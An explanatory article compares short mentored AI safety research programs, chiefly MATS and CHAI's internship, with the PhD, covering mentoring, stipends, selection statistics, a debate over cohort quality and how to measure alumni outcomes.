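# Short mentored research programs in AI safety (MATS, CHAI internships) compared with the PhD

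## How a short program and a PhD each train a researcher

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers neither intended nor foresaw. Two common routes into the field are the PhD and the short mentored program. A PhD is a university research degree that takes roughly three to six years and ends in a dissertation. A short mentored program pairs a junior researcher (the fellow) with a senior one (the mentor) for a project of about three months. Some fellows use such a program as a trial before a PhD, others in place of one. The programs also admit people who already have a PhD or are partway through one.

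The internship at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is one of the older programs. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs a much larger one.

### Learning to judge research

Both routes are apprenticeships. A beginner can learn statistics or programming from a textbook, but a textbook is little help in deciding which of ten possible experiments to spend the next three months on. Junior researchers learn this by proposing ideas, such as a question or an explanation for an odd result, and hearing a senior researcher's judgement and reasons. After enough rounds, the junior researcher starts to predict the judgement and drops weak ideas without help. Researchers use the term "research taste" for this ability to tell in advance which questions and methods are worth pursuing.

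In a hypothetical project, a fellow wants to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. The mentor notices that the lies in the dataset tend to be shorter than the true statements, so a probe could score well just by detecting length. The fellow rebuilds the dataset, which rescues the project. If the fellow also gets into the habit of looking for the boring explanation first, that will help with later projects too.

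The method works only if the junior researcher makes some of the proposals and the senior researcher explains the verdicts. A fellow who is handed a finished plan may well produce a better paper in three months, but gets less practice at choosing what to work on. Choosing may be becoming the scarcer skill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a 2026 call for senior applicants that, as models improve, framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing increasingly matter most in AI research. This is one employer's view in a recruiting notice, but it is consistent with AI systems doing more of the coding.

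### The CHAI internship

CHAI's program grew out of a joint call for summer researchers that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a nonprofit near the Berkeley campus, published on 11 February 2017. The two organizations described the scheme as new and somewhat experimental. Applicants wrote a one- or two-page proposal aimed at a particular adviser's interests, but they would not have to follow it afterwards. Supervisors would guide research but not teach the background material. The organizers expected to take people who had or were pursuing a PhD, along with exceptional undergraduates and master's students who could show publications or projects.

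CHAI soon had its own fellows, whom it calls interns. According to CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019), each intern took an individual project from first idea to publication, mentored by one of the center's PhD students, and got a taste of what a PhD would be like. Much of this design has lasted. CHAI (2021) announced sixteen interns and collaborators, its largest group until then, with graduate students mentoring them remotely. One of the sixteen, Neel Nanda, has since mentored about 60 MATS fellows. Rachum (2025), in *Research update*, describes working in the Berkeley office with 20 other interns, each with a research direction, though many had teamed up.

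At CHAI, mentors pick their own fellows. The autumn 2023 forum post *CHAI internship applications are open* reproduces the center's announcement, which describes four phases. CHAI first reviews applications for motivation, research potential, grades, experience and programming ability. Those who pass take an online programming test. Any interested mentors then contact the applicant for interviews. Each offer comes from a specific mentor, and an applicant with several offers chooses among them. Most fellows arrive without a project in mind, so CHAI looks for a mentor who already has an idea that suits them. In those cases, the mentor decides what to work on before the fellow starts, which is the first and perhaps largest judgement in the research.

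Mentors in short programs are often still in training. CHAI has profiled ten prospective mentors for applicants, including a fourth-year PhD student and a senior scientist. A PhD student probably has more time for a fellow than a professor would, and more recent experience running experiments, but has seen fewer projects succeed or fail.

A CHAI internship typically lasts 12 to 16 weeks, with a flexible start date. In the 2023 round, CHAI paid interns $5,000 a month in Berkeley and $3,500 a month for remote work. CHAI (2024) also offered enrolled students a policy internship with the same length and in-person pay. These interns were to lead a project and publish it as first author.

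The usual product is a workshop paper, a short paper for a specialist meeting attached to a larger conference, where the bar is generally lower than at the main event. CHAI (2020) told applicants only that a project might end in a workshop or conference paper. According to the listing *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, most projects lead to first-author workshop papers. An AI system wrote the listing's text, so it should be read with some caution, but the pay and duration match CHAI's own earlier figures. For example, CHAI reports that in 2024 a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a paper on social choice and AI alignment by Tianyi Qiu, an intern.

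It is unclear whether CHAI will take fellows in 2027. Applications for 2026 closed on 5 October 2025, and the center's news page has no call for 2027, though this does not prove that the program has stopped. The technical rounds of 2020, 2023 and 2025 all closed between October and mid-December, so anyone counting on a place in 2027 may want to ask the center directly.

### MATS, step by step

**Matching.** Applicants to MATS start with tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who advance then apply to streams within a track, each of which is one mentor or team with a shared research agenda. Mentors rank the applicants they would like to work with, applicants submit their own rankings, and MATS uses both to match them and make offers. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors, which seems fair because a fellow joins a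 particular person's research, as at CHAI.

Fellows usually scope a project with their mentor in the first weeks. In a January 2026 guide for applicants, MATS says fellows use this period to refine or rethink an idea, learn how their mentor prefers to work, and calibrate what "good progress" looks like in open-ended research. Learning to judge progress comes closest to training in research taste.

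How much a fellow helps shape the project depends heavily on the stream. In the stream that Anthropic researchers lead, mentors pitch projects at an opening session, and fellows can pitch ideas too. Fellows get about a week to try some projects out, and from the second week each works with whoever pitched the chosen one. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. A biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 run gave fellows wide latitude to define a project, subject to agreement, and warned that he would not debug code. Arthur Conmy, who mentors interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), likes to be closely involved and finds it somewhat easier to direct a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. A fellow who already works fast but is unsure what to pursue would probably do well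 with him, though perhaps with less practice at directing research alone.

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group in Berkeley, two to three hours is not uncommon. Some biosecurity mentors offer one meeting of 30 to 60 minutes. Conmy uses his scheduled hour for a group meeting and has other conversations as needed.

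Most MATS fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who is not their mentor. Research managers track progress, help with stalled projects, comment on research plans and talk to the mentor. They also coach fellows on productivity, job applications and conference submissions. A PhD student may get such help from a supervisor or an older student, but a university department does not normally employ someone to provide it each week.

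**Two milestones.** Fellows submit a research plan, traditionally midway through, and present a poster at a symposium at the end.

After the main program, fellows can apply for a funded research extension of 6 to 12 months, which typically begins about two weeks later. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones. About 75% of all fellows continue, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply. If both figures describe the same cohorts, more than nine in ten fellows apply. MATS expects fellows to work very independently by this stage, and it estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of fellows' total time in the program. So for most fellows, MATS resembles a research position of nine to fifteen months with an early review.

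### Growth and current terms of MATS

MATS began with a small cohort in the winter of 2021–22. When it opened applications for summer 2026, it had counted 446 fellows over four years. It planned that summer's cohort to be its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. By August 2026, it reported a total of over 630 researchers.

The winter 2027 MATS program runs for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April. Fellows receive a stipend of $6,400 a month, and MATS covers their housing, meals and travel. They also get a monthly budget for processors and model access of up to $16,000 on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others. Applications for winter have closed. Applications for the summer 2027 program, which has a stipend of $19,200 for 12 weeks, open on 17 December 2026.

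The autumn 2026 run, which ended on 4 December, was two weeks shorter. MATS paid $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for compute, and provided the same housing, meals and travel. This was its first autumn cohort, part of a move to three runs a year, and the first with tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations and building the field.

### The PhD on the same points

A PhD student in computer science applies to a department, a supervisor or both, depending on the university. In the United States the degree usually takes five or six years. Students spend part of the first two years on courses, pass a qualifying exam, and then write a dissertation under an advisor and a small faculty committee. Many also teach. British students usually finish in three to four years because they start research almost at once, often after a master's degree. They typically have a main supervisor and at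 least one other, pass a progress review after about a year, and defend the thesis before examiners.

PhD students are paid less than MATS fellows, but for longer. The US National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, a competitive national award, pays $37,000 a year for three years, and departments fund most other students through research or teaching posts at rates that vary widely. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, set its minimum stipend at £20,780 for 2025–26 and pays tuition fees on top. The winter 2027 MATS stipend is equivalent to $76,800 a year, about twice the American award, and fellows also get free housing. But the stipend stops after 12 weeks unless the fellow wins an extension, whereas a funded PhD student can usually plan several years ahead.

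No national rule in either country sets how many hours a supervisor must give. Universities set their own minimums, and in practice supervisors and students meet anywhere from several times a week to a few times a term. A PhD student's work must also pass several checks that the supervisor doesn't control, such as the qualifying examination, journal and conference review, and the final examination. The PhD is also a credential that some employers require. For example, CHAI's two-year research fellowship is only open to people who have a PhD or are about to get one, according to its *Work With Us* page. MATS awards no degree, and it advises people who mainly want an academic credential to reconsider applying.

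### An illustration: hours alone with a mentor

To compare the amount of personal guidance roughly, suppose that a MATS mentor meets a fellow alone for an hour every week, including during the extension, and that a PhD supervisor meets a student alone for an hour every two weeks. The weekly hour is the MATS minimum, applied here to individual meetings. The PhD figure is an assumption, and the last row of the table varies it.

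| Route | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12-week program | 12 weeks × 1 hour | 12 |
| Program and 6-month extension | 38 weeks × 1 hour | 38 |
| Program and 12-month extension | 64 weeks × 1 hour | 64 |
| Five-year PhD, fortnightly meetings | 130 fortnights × 1 hour | 130 |
| Five-year PhD, weekly meetings | 260 weeks × 1 hour | 260 |

On these assumptions, the fellow gets twice as much guidance per week, but the PhD student gets two to eleven times as much in total. With real mentors' hours, the ranges overlap. An ARC fellow with three hours a week would have 36 hours after 12 weeks and, if the pace held, 192 after a full extension. A British student with fortnightly meetings over four years would have 104 hours.

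The count omits much of the teaching. ARC expects a typical fellow to spend about a quarter of the time collaborating with others or learning about their research. Weekly meetings with a research manager could double a fellow's hours of individual support, though the manager may know little about the fellow's subject. Senior students and postdocs do much of the daily teaching in a university lab, and some MATS fellows get similar help. For example, one biosecurity mentor expects a postdoc or PhD student in his group to give feedback roughly every week. The hours also differ in value, because a mentor who explains why an idea is weak teaches more in 20 minutes than one who spends an hour approving results.

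The PhD's length is also an advantage, one that more frequent meetings cannot easily replace. Researchers often can't tell whether a question was a good one until reviewers have read the paper and other people have tried to build on it, which can take a year or more. A PhD student has time to choose several questions, see how they turn out, and choose again, while a fellow in a 12-week program usually chooses one and leaves before finding out. MATS acknowledged a related limit in 2026, when it launched a separate Residency of 6 to 24 months and argued that foundational safety problems often need years of sustained work.

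## Who gets in, and whether quality has held up

MATS rejects roughly 19 of every 20 applicants, most of them before they reach a mentor. The most detailed account of how it selects people is MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application records dated 10 May. Its working notes suggest that an AI system did part of the analysis, and the commentary sometimes contradicts the tables, which are probably more reliable. The tables show 126 offers for summer 2026, which fits the planned size of the cohort.

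### From application to offer

Applicants for summer 2026 began with a general form, which MATS expected to take one to two hours, and chose one or more tracks. A large language model screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. A model also graded the remaining applications against written rubrics. On the empirical track, MATS combined these grades into a single score and passed roughly the top 600 applicants to the streams. With the other tracks, about 800 people got that far. The streams then set work tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted. The counts come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

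| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the automated screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people on the streams' rankings went on a waiting list. Applicants could choose several tracks. Offers went to 6.4% of the 1,683 who chose the empirical track and 3.8% of the 445 who chose policy and strategy.

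The first automated screen removed fewer than one applicant in ten, so for most people the rubric score mattered much more. On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS first multiplied the research grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams' work.

An applicant with grades of 80 for research, 70 for technical execution and 60 for soft skills would score 73.5 with directly relevant experience, but 57.5 with experience from a distant field. In the second case, raising the research grade to 90 would add 3 points, while moving from "distant" to "adjacent" experience would add 10. So a physicist or biologist might gain more from a credible first project in AI safety than from another good paper in their old field.

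The process has changed since then. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS asked applicants to write two answers of about 200 to 600 words each and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Some tracks had further questions. MATS contacts referees only for selected candidates in the second stage.

Places have become much harder to get. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, gave figures in the comments under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025). MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). The summer 2026 rate was slightly higher, at 5.7%, but MATS may have counted applicants differently. An acceptance rate mostly measures how many people apply, so it would fall if thousands of weak candidates applied, even if the same people got in.

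### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS's choice of mentors largely determines what research it will support. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors together wanted 223 fellows, but MATS had room for about 80. It recruited 12 advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers to rate the prospective mentors from 1 to 10. Most advisers rated only those in areas they knew, and all but one prospective mentor got at least three ratings.

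MATS generally accepted mentor applicants whose ratings from advisers averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep the range of research broad, and it paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas. Ten of the advisers later let MATS publish their names, including Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. MATS ignored any ratings that advisers gave themselves, which implies that some advisers were also applying to be mentors.

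MATS selects people through what it calls a "chain of trust", in which it picks advisers, who pick mentors, who pick fellows. The staff therefore don't need to be experts in every branch of AI safety. But if the advisers share a blind spot, the mentors and fellows will probably have it too. The advisers' influence has also grown as mentor places have become more competitive. According to Kidd, MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 and 27% of them for winter 2026.

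### What selection predicts

Applicants to several MATS cohorts took a standard programming test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether they got in and how their mentors rated them during the program.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how closely admission tracked test scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher test score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, the AUC was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. This relationship is fairly strong, but partly circular, because MATS used the test in selection.

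The test did not predict mentor evaluations. The correlations in the three cohorts, each with only 57 to 71 fellows, were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. The pooled correlation is about −0.09, with a 95% range of roughly −0.23 to +0.06, so a strong positive relationship among admitted fellows is unlikely.

Coding skill may still matter. Only admitted people have mentor evaluations, and studying them alone shrinks the correlation between coding scores and evaluations in two ways. Their scores are bunched at the high end, which leaves less variation to study. People who got in despite a weak coding score also usually had some other strength, such as an unusually good research record, that helps them once they arrive.

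Selecting applicants on several skills at once can greatly weaken the correlation between each skill and performance among those admitted. Suppose coding and research ability are unrelated in the applicant pool and matter equally for performance, while luck and everything else matter as much as the two combined. Coding ability then has a correlation of 0.50 with performance across the whole pool. If all the quantities are normally distributed and a program admits the top 5% on combined coding and research ability, the correlation falls to about 0.12 among those admitted. A cohort of 70 fellows would be too small to reliably distinguish that from zero.

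MATS's own data show a similar drop. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that its rubric score predicted which empirical applicants a stream would rank, with an AUC of 0.82 in the whole pool but only 0.68 among those who had reached the streams. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because people with low scores never could be ranked. Studies of whether entrance exams predict success in a PhD have the same problem.

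The May analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that among people strong enough to get in, a higher coding score is little reason to prefer one over another. The test may still be useful for finding applicants who can't program well enough to do the work.

Adding more information from the application helped only a little. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines coding scores, education and background, plus reviewers' grades in the later two cohorts. A statistical model using these features accounted for 8% of the variance in fellows' mentor evaluations in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0.

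Even these figures are probably too high. The cohorts had 57, 67 and 55 fellows with complete data, and a model with several inputs will fit some of the noise in a group that small. Seven random inputs would explain, on average, about 11% of the variance in cohort 8.0 and 13% in cohort 9.0. Applications probably do contain some real signal, but most of what separates a highly rated fellow from an average one doesn't show in them. It may depend on the project, the match with the mentor or the mentor's standards. A narrow rejection is therefore weak evidence of how well the applicant would have done.

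### The dispute over quality

Kidd argued in his post that AI safety needs many more founders and people who recruit and train others. He responded to the worry that rapid growth would dilute the field by saying that programs such as MATS can enforce high standards. In the comments, he added that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, strongly disagreed. He thought it obvious that the median fellow had become worse over the last few cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a program, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He allowed that recent fellows might be better machine-learning researchers than the early ones, but considered them worse contributors to AI safety.

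Kidd pointed to the falling acceptance rate and said that measures of technical ability, such as mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores, had consistently risen. From his own experience, he thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. Habryka replied that his worry already assumed more competition. He argued that as a program gains prestige and leads to well-paid jobs, it attracts people who mainly want those things and who learn to look like what the selectors want. That would also make the acceptance rate fall.

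Habryka and Kidd agreed on more than their tone suggests. Habryka guessed that ratings had risen because more mentors wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd called this basically correct and said he saw it as an advantage. He said mentors increasingly cared about carrying out research well, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He also said that MATS had repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but engagement was low. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what makes a good fellow.

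A fellow who took part in both cohort 4.0, in 2023, and cohort 8.0, in 2025, met excellent people in 8.0 but guessed that quality had slipped slightly, with fewer people who were deeply impressive. The fellow also remembered more very incompetent people in 4.0. Some fellows in 8.0 seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. This is one person's memory. But if a few exceptional researchers produce most of the valuable work, a cohort with fewer very weak and very strong researchers could be better on average and still achieve less.

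Another commenter suggested an innocent explanation for a decline in prior knowledge: people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first cohorts, so fewer of them were left for the later, larger ones.

### What mentor evaluations can show

The evaluations in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* are the closest thing to a direct test.

| Cohort | Fellows evaluated | Mean score out of ten | Share scoring 8 or more |
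|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 (winter 2026) | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Only the first three of these cohorts had finished when Kidd and Habryka argued, and their means are nearly the same. That gives little support to Kidd's statement that mentor ratings had consistently increased, unless the rise came earlier. Cohort 9.0 did better, particularly in its share of high scores, but one cohort is weak evidence of a trend. The table shows no sign of the steady decline Habryka described. Keeping the average steady while the program grew would also be something of an achievement.

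However, the scores can't settle the dispute. A different group of mentors rated each cohort, and nobody calibrated the ratings across groups. If mentors raise their expectations as fellows improve, the average will stay flat. If MATS adds mentors who mostly want fast programmers, and finds such fellows for them, scores can rise while understanding of AI risk falls. Mentors are also rating people they chose themselves. And the table starts with cohort 6.0, so it leaves out the early fellows whom Habryka thought were better.

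Mentors rate fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four ratings tend to rise and fall together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that a single factor, roughly the mentor's overall impression, accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments probably gives higher marks for safety knowledge as well. The ratings are therefore poorly suited to detecting the change Habryka alleges, in which skill rises while understanding falls.

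Outside reviewers also don't agree much with mentors. MATS has reviewers score fellows' research plans, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* gives correlations between these scores and mentor evaluations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. The reviewers and mentors may value different things, or both sets of scores may be noisy.

A better test would give every cohort the same questions about AI risk, without internet access, and have the answers marked by graders who don't know which cohort wrote them. The fellow from cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 proposed something similar for admissions. MATS has taken a small step in this direction. Its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the summer 2026 application asked people to rank AI risks and scored how closely their rankings matched a reference order. But an applicant can match the order without being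 able to explain it, and can probably guess which answers MATS prefers.

### Shallow projects and neglected problems

One MATS mentor in the same discussion cared less about whether fellows worry about existential risk than about whether they want to understand deeply how intelligence works. At a recent poster session, this mentor thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. Deep work is hard to complete in three months, and a fellow's career benefits most from a project that outsiders can easily judge, even when the mentor would prefer slow thinking. The mentor's own internship in 2017 was largely three months of thinking, and it produced some blog posts.

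Fellows do face career pressure. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, over 60% of fellows told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle. When another commenter argued that competition for extensions left fellows little time to discuss strategy, Kidd conceded the point but noted that most fellows get an extension. That should ease the pressure to impress MATS, and an extension gives a project more time, but fellows still need to impress a later employer or PhD committee.

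Fellows who want slower work can look for a stream that allows it. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives his fellows wide freedom as long as they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting, according to MATS's *Richard Ngo* page. The mentor who criticized the posters had begun choosing fellows who would be happy to think for the whole program without feeling pressure to produce something presentable.

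A harsher critic wrote that MATS had thrown out nearly all the mentors working on the real problems of technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd answered that the complaint referred to two mentors. He considered the research of both important and called the decision tough, informed by the selection committee and feedback from past fellows. He said one of them had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. The critic confirmed that they meant these two mentors, admitted not knowing the details, and called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered. But the critic still held that MATS should take responsibility for its research priorities and not defer to a committee.

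Two mentors are far from nearly all, but the point about committees has some merit. Only one of the 12 advisers for winter 2024–25 worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealized agents reason and act. Averaging ratings also tends to favor research that nobody dislikes. A mentor with ratings of 10, 10, 4 and 3 averages 6.75 and misses the usual cut-off, while one with four 7s clears it. MATS takes some mentors from the 5-to-7 band partly to correct for this.

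In that round, MATS accepted 6 of 15 applicants on its agency track, which included agent foundations, compared with 7 of 24 in interpretability and 11 of 18 in oversight and control, which covers ways to supervise and restrain AI systems. These results don't suggest that MATS was shutting theory out. But the agency track also covered work on cooperation between AI systems, which is more applied, and its mentors received 10 of the 77 fellows, compared with 24 for oversight and control. Applicants interested in theory could still get in, but they had fewer mentors to choose from.

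## What becomes of fellows, and how much the program caused

Most MATS alumni whose careers have been traced now work in AI safety. It is much less clear how many would be working in the field without MATS, because nobody has compared its fellows with similar people who didn't take part.

### What alumni report

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 29% did alignment research independently. Independent research is harder to count as a success, since it often depends on short grants. One respondent had tried living on such grants and found it too stressful.

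Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment work during or after the program, most often as a LessWrong post (45%). Such posts can contain serious work, but they haven't passed peer review, so this figure isn't comparable to a PhD student's publication record.

The low response rate makes the share of alumni working in alignment very uncertain. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them didn't reply. About 56 respondents (78%) worked in alignment, either employed or independently. If none of the other 85 did, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. People whose careers went well are probably more likely to answer a survey from the program that trained them. If the alumni who didn't reply were half as likely as the respondents to work in alignment, the share would be about 57%.

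A smaller follow-up was less encouraging. MATS contacted fellows about five months after an extension that ended in July 2024, and 18 of the 36 responded. Eleven worked full-time on AI safety, four did some safety-related work, and three had no job. Six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were doing a PhD. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab (a company that develops the most advanced models), but MATS found no clear case of one of them doing so. These fellows had been selected twice, first for the program and then for the extension. However, five months is a short time to find a research job, and 18 people is a small sample.

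Publication counts don't depend on alumni answering a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker of papers by alumni and groups people by the last phase they completed. In the summer 2024 cohort, 26 of the 42 fellows who stopped after the main program had published, compared with 31 of the 33 who went on to the extension. The gap was narrower in the next cohort, at 19 of 27 compared with 37 of 46. The extra months probably help, but MATS also chooses the more promising fellows for the extension. Comparing early cohorts with late ones is even less informative, because the late ones have had less time to publish. Cohort 9.0 had had about six months, compared with about two years for cohort 6.0, and 12 of its 87 fellows had a publication.

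### The 80% figure

In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS said that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. In another announcement for the same cohort, it specified that both figures describe alumni who graduated before 2025. The restriction is sensible because many later fellows were still in the extension or looking for work. MATS did not explain in either announcement who counts as working in AI safety or how it got the figures.

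The 80% figure may come from a better method than a survey. When MATS published the 2024 results, it said it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% comes from that research, non-response is much less of a problem, and the 2024 respondents were probably fairly typical.

The best outside check is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 profiles from nine programs, including 218 from MATS but none from CHAI. Clay also found that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He calls the result directional, and he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work. The dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field have less reason to do. Some profiles belong to current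 participants, which may have raised the figure if Clay counted them as working in the field.

About 11% of the people in Clay's dataset did another fellowship afterwards (7% for MATS). Clay found this inefficient. A commenter replied that some people may need three months of funding and mentoring to change careers, and others six. Either way, people in a second fellowship haven't yet found a lasting place in the field.

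MATS is more open about its results than most comparable programs. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* found that the best-funded organizations tended to share the fewest details, and that some of the most impressive placement rates appeared only in recruitment posts or donation appeals. Programs that publish full reports, including MATS, gave more modest figures.

### CHAI's interns

CHAI doesn't appear to publish systematic figures on what becomes of its interns, but it has announced individual moves. It reported that, of its 2017 and 2018 interns, Beth Barnes had taken a job at DeepMind and Chris Cundy had started a PhD at Stanford. Steven Wang, another intern from those years, became a research engineer at CHAI, and CHAI (2021) reported that he was leaving for a master's degree at ETH Zurich.

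These examples show that the internship can lead to a PhD, another degree or a company, but not how often, because CHAI has little reason to announce that a former intern left the field. An applicant could learn more by asking a prospective mentor for the names of all their past interns and looking up each one.

### Placement is not effect

Even a perfectly measured placement rate would be weak evidence of how much MATS caused. If 80% of fellows ended up in AI safety, and 60% of equally strong people would do so without a place in the program, then MATS would have changed the outcome for 20 fellows in every 100, or a quarter of the 80 who entered the field.

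The comparison rate might well be high, since MATS takes about one applicant in 20 and its fellows tend to have good prospects already. Of the 2024 respondents, 40% had a master's degree and 20% a PhD. MATS wrote in 2023 that fellows generally came from communities already concerned with AI safety. Applications also partly predict later publication, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78, though the small cohorts probably inflate these figures too. In the two cohorts where reviewers scored applicants' earlier publications, that score was the strongest predictor of later publication.

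MATS has said that much of its impact comes from speeding up people who might have entered the field anyway. It describes their realistic alternative as applying for a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor answers their emails. The claim is reasonable, but it lowers the value of a placement. If someone would have become a safety researcher a year later without MATS, the program deserves credit for a year of their work, and perhaps for better training, but not for their whole career.

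Alumni give mixed estimates of how much MATS contributed to their publications. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% had published alignment research, so the 78% presumably refers to those who had published. An alumnus who thought there was only a one-in-five chance could also honestly choose "possibly". Fewer people reported a specific gain: 10% said MATS sped up publication by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said the quality was much higher.

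A few alumni make much stronger claims. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, has said that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research group founded by alumni, thinks something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. If Hobbhahn is right, that one case could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements. But Kidd, whose program benefits from such stories, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he expected most of the founders had already been interested in founding things.

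In its 2025 alumni survey, MATS asked how the program had helped and received 123 replies. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |

Skill is the most common single answer, but résumé, connections and references together account for more mentions. The accompanying commentary says that connections and résumé effects dominate the list. The distinction matters because the field gains if a fellow becomes a better researcher. If a fellow gets a job because of a stronger résumé, another candidate may have lost it, and the field gains only if the employer made a better choice.

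Some alumni reported negative effects in the 2024 survey. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another had slightly strained their relationship with a PhD supervisor by leaving for a while to do unrelated work. A third came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. MATS doesn't say how common such experiences were, but many alumni answered "no" when asked about negative effects.

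### A better test

MATS could learn much more about the program's effect by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list alongside the 126 who received offers. Streams had ranked both groups, so the two are far more alike than fellows and ordinary rejected applicants are.

In a good study, researchers would choose the outcomes in advance, such as whether each person is doing paid safety research after two years. They would check public records for everyone in both the offer and waitlist groups, and someone who didn't know who had received an offer would judge the doubtful cases. Waitlisted people who later got a place should stay in the waitlist group for the main analysis, because moving them would put the strongest of the waitlisted among the fellows and make MATS look better than it is.

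One weakness of the test is that, with groups of this size, it can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. For example, if 80% of the people with offers were in safety research after two years, the study would probably detect a difference from a waitlist figure of 60%, but could easily miss a difference from one of 70%. This is a serious limit, because an effect of 10 points would be worthwhile.

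The groups also weren't equal at the start, because streams preferred the people who got offers, and part of any gap in outcomes would reflect that selection. Mentors may not be able to rank applicants this strong very accurately, which would make the bias smaller, but nobody knows by how much. Some waitlisted people will also join other programs, so the study would measure the benefit of MATS over the next-best option, which is arguably the right comparison for an applicant.

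A lottery for the last places would solve the problem of unequal groups. Streams could list the applicants they can't rank against one another, and MATS could choose among them at random. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take roughly 300 people in each group, so MATS would have to pool results from many cohorts.

### The cost of an additional researcher

The summer 2026 program gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget. Under the terms MATS advertised for the ten-week autumn run, the stipend and compute budget together came to a little over $30,000 per fellow. They can reach about $67,000 on technical tracks in winter 2027. These figures exclude housing, meals, travel, staff and the extension.

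At $27,000 per fellow and an 80% placement rate, MATS spends at least $33,750 for each alumnus in AI safety. If a quarter of those alumni would have worked outside AI safety without the program, the cost per additional researcher is $135,000. If a tenth would have, it is $337,500. The estimate therefore depends much more on this unknown share than on the exact size of the stipend. For fellows who would have entered the field later anyway, cost per year gained would be a better measure.

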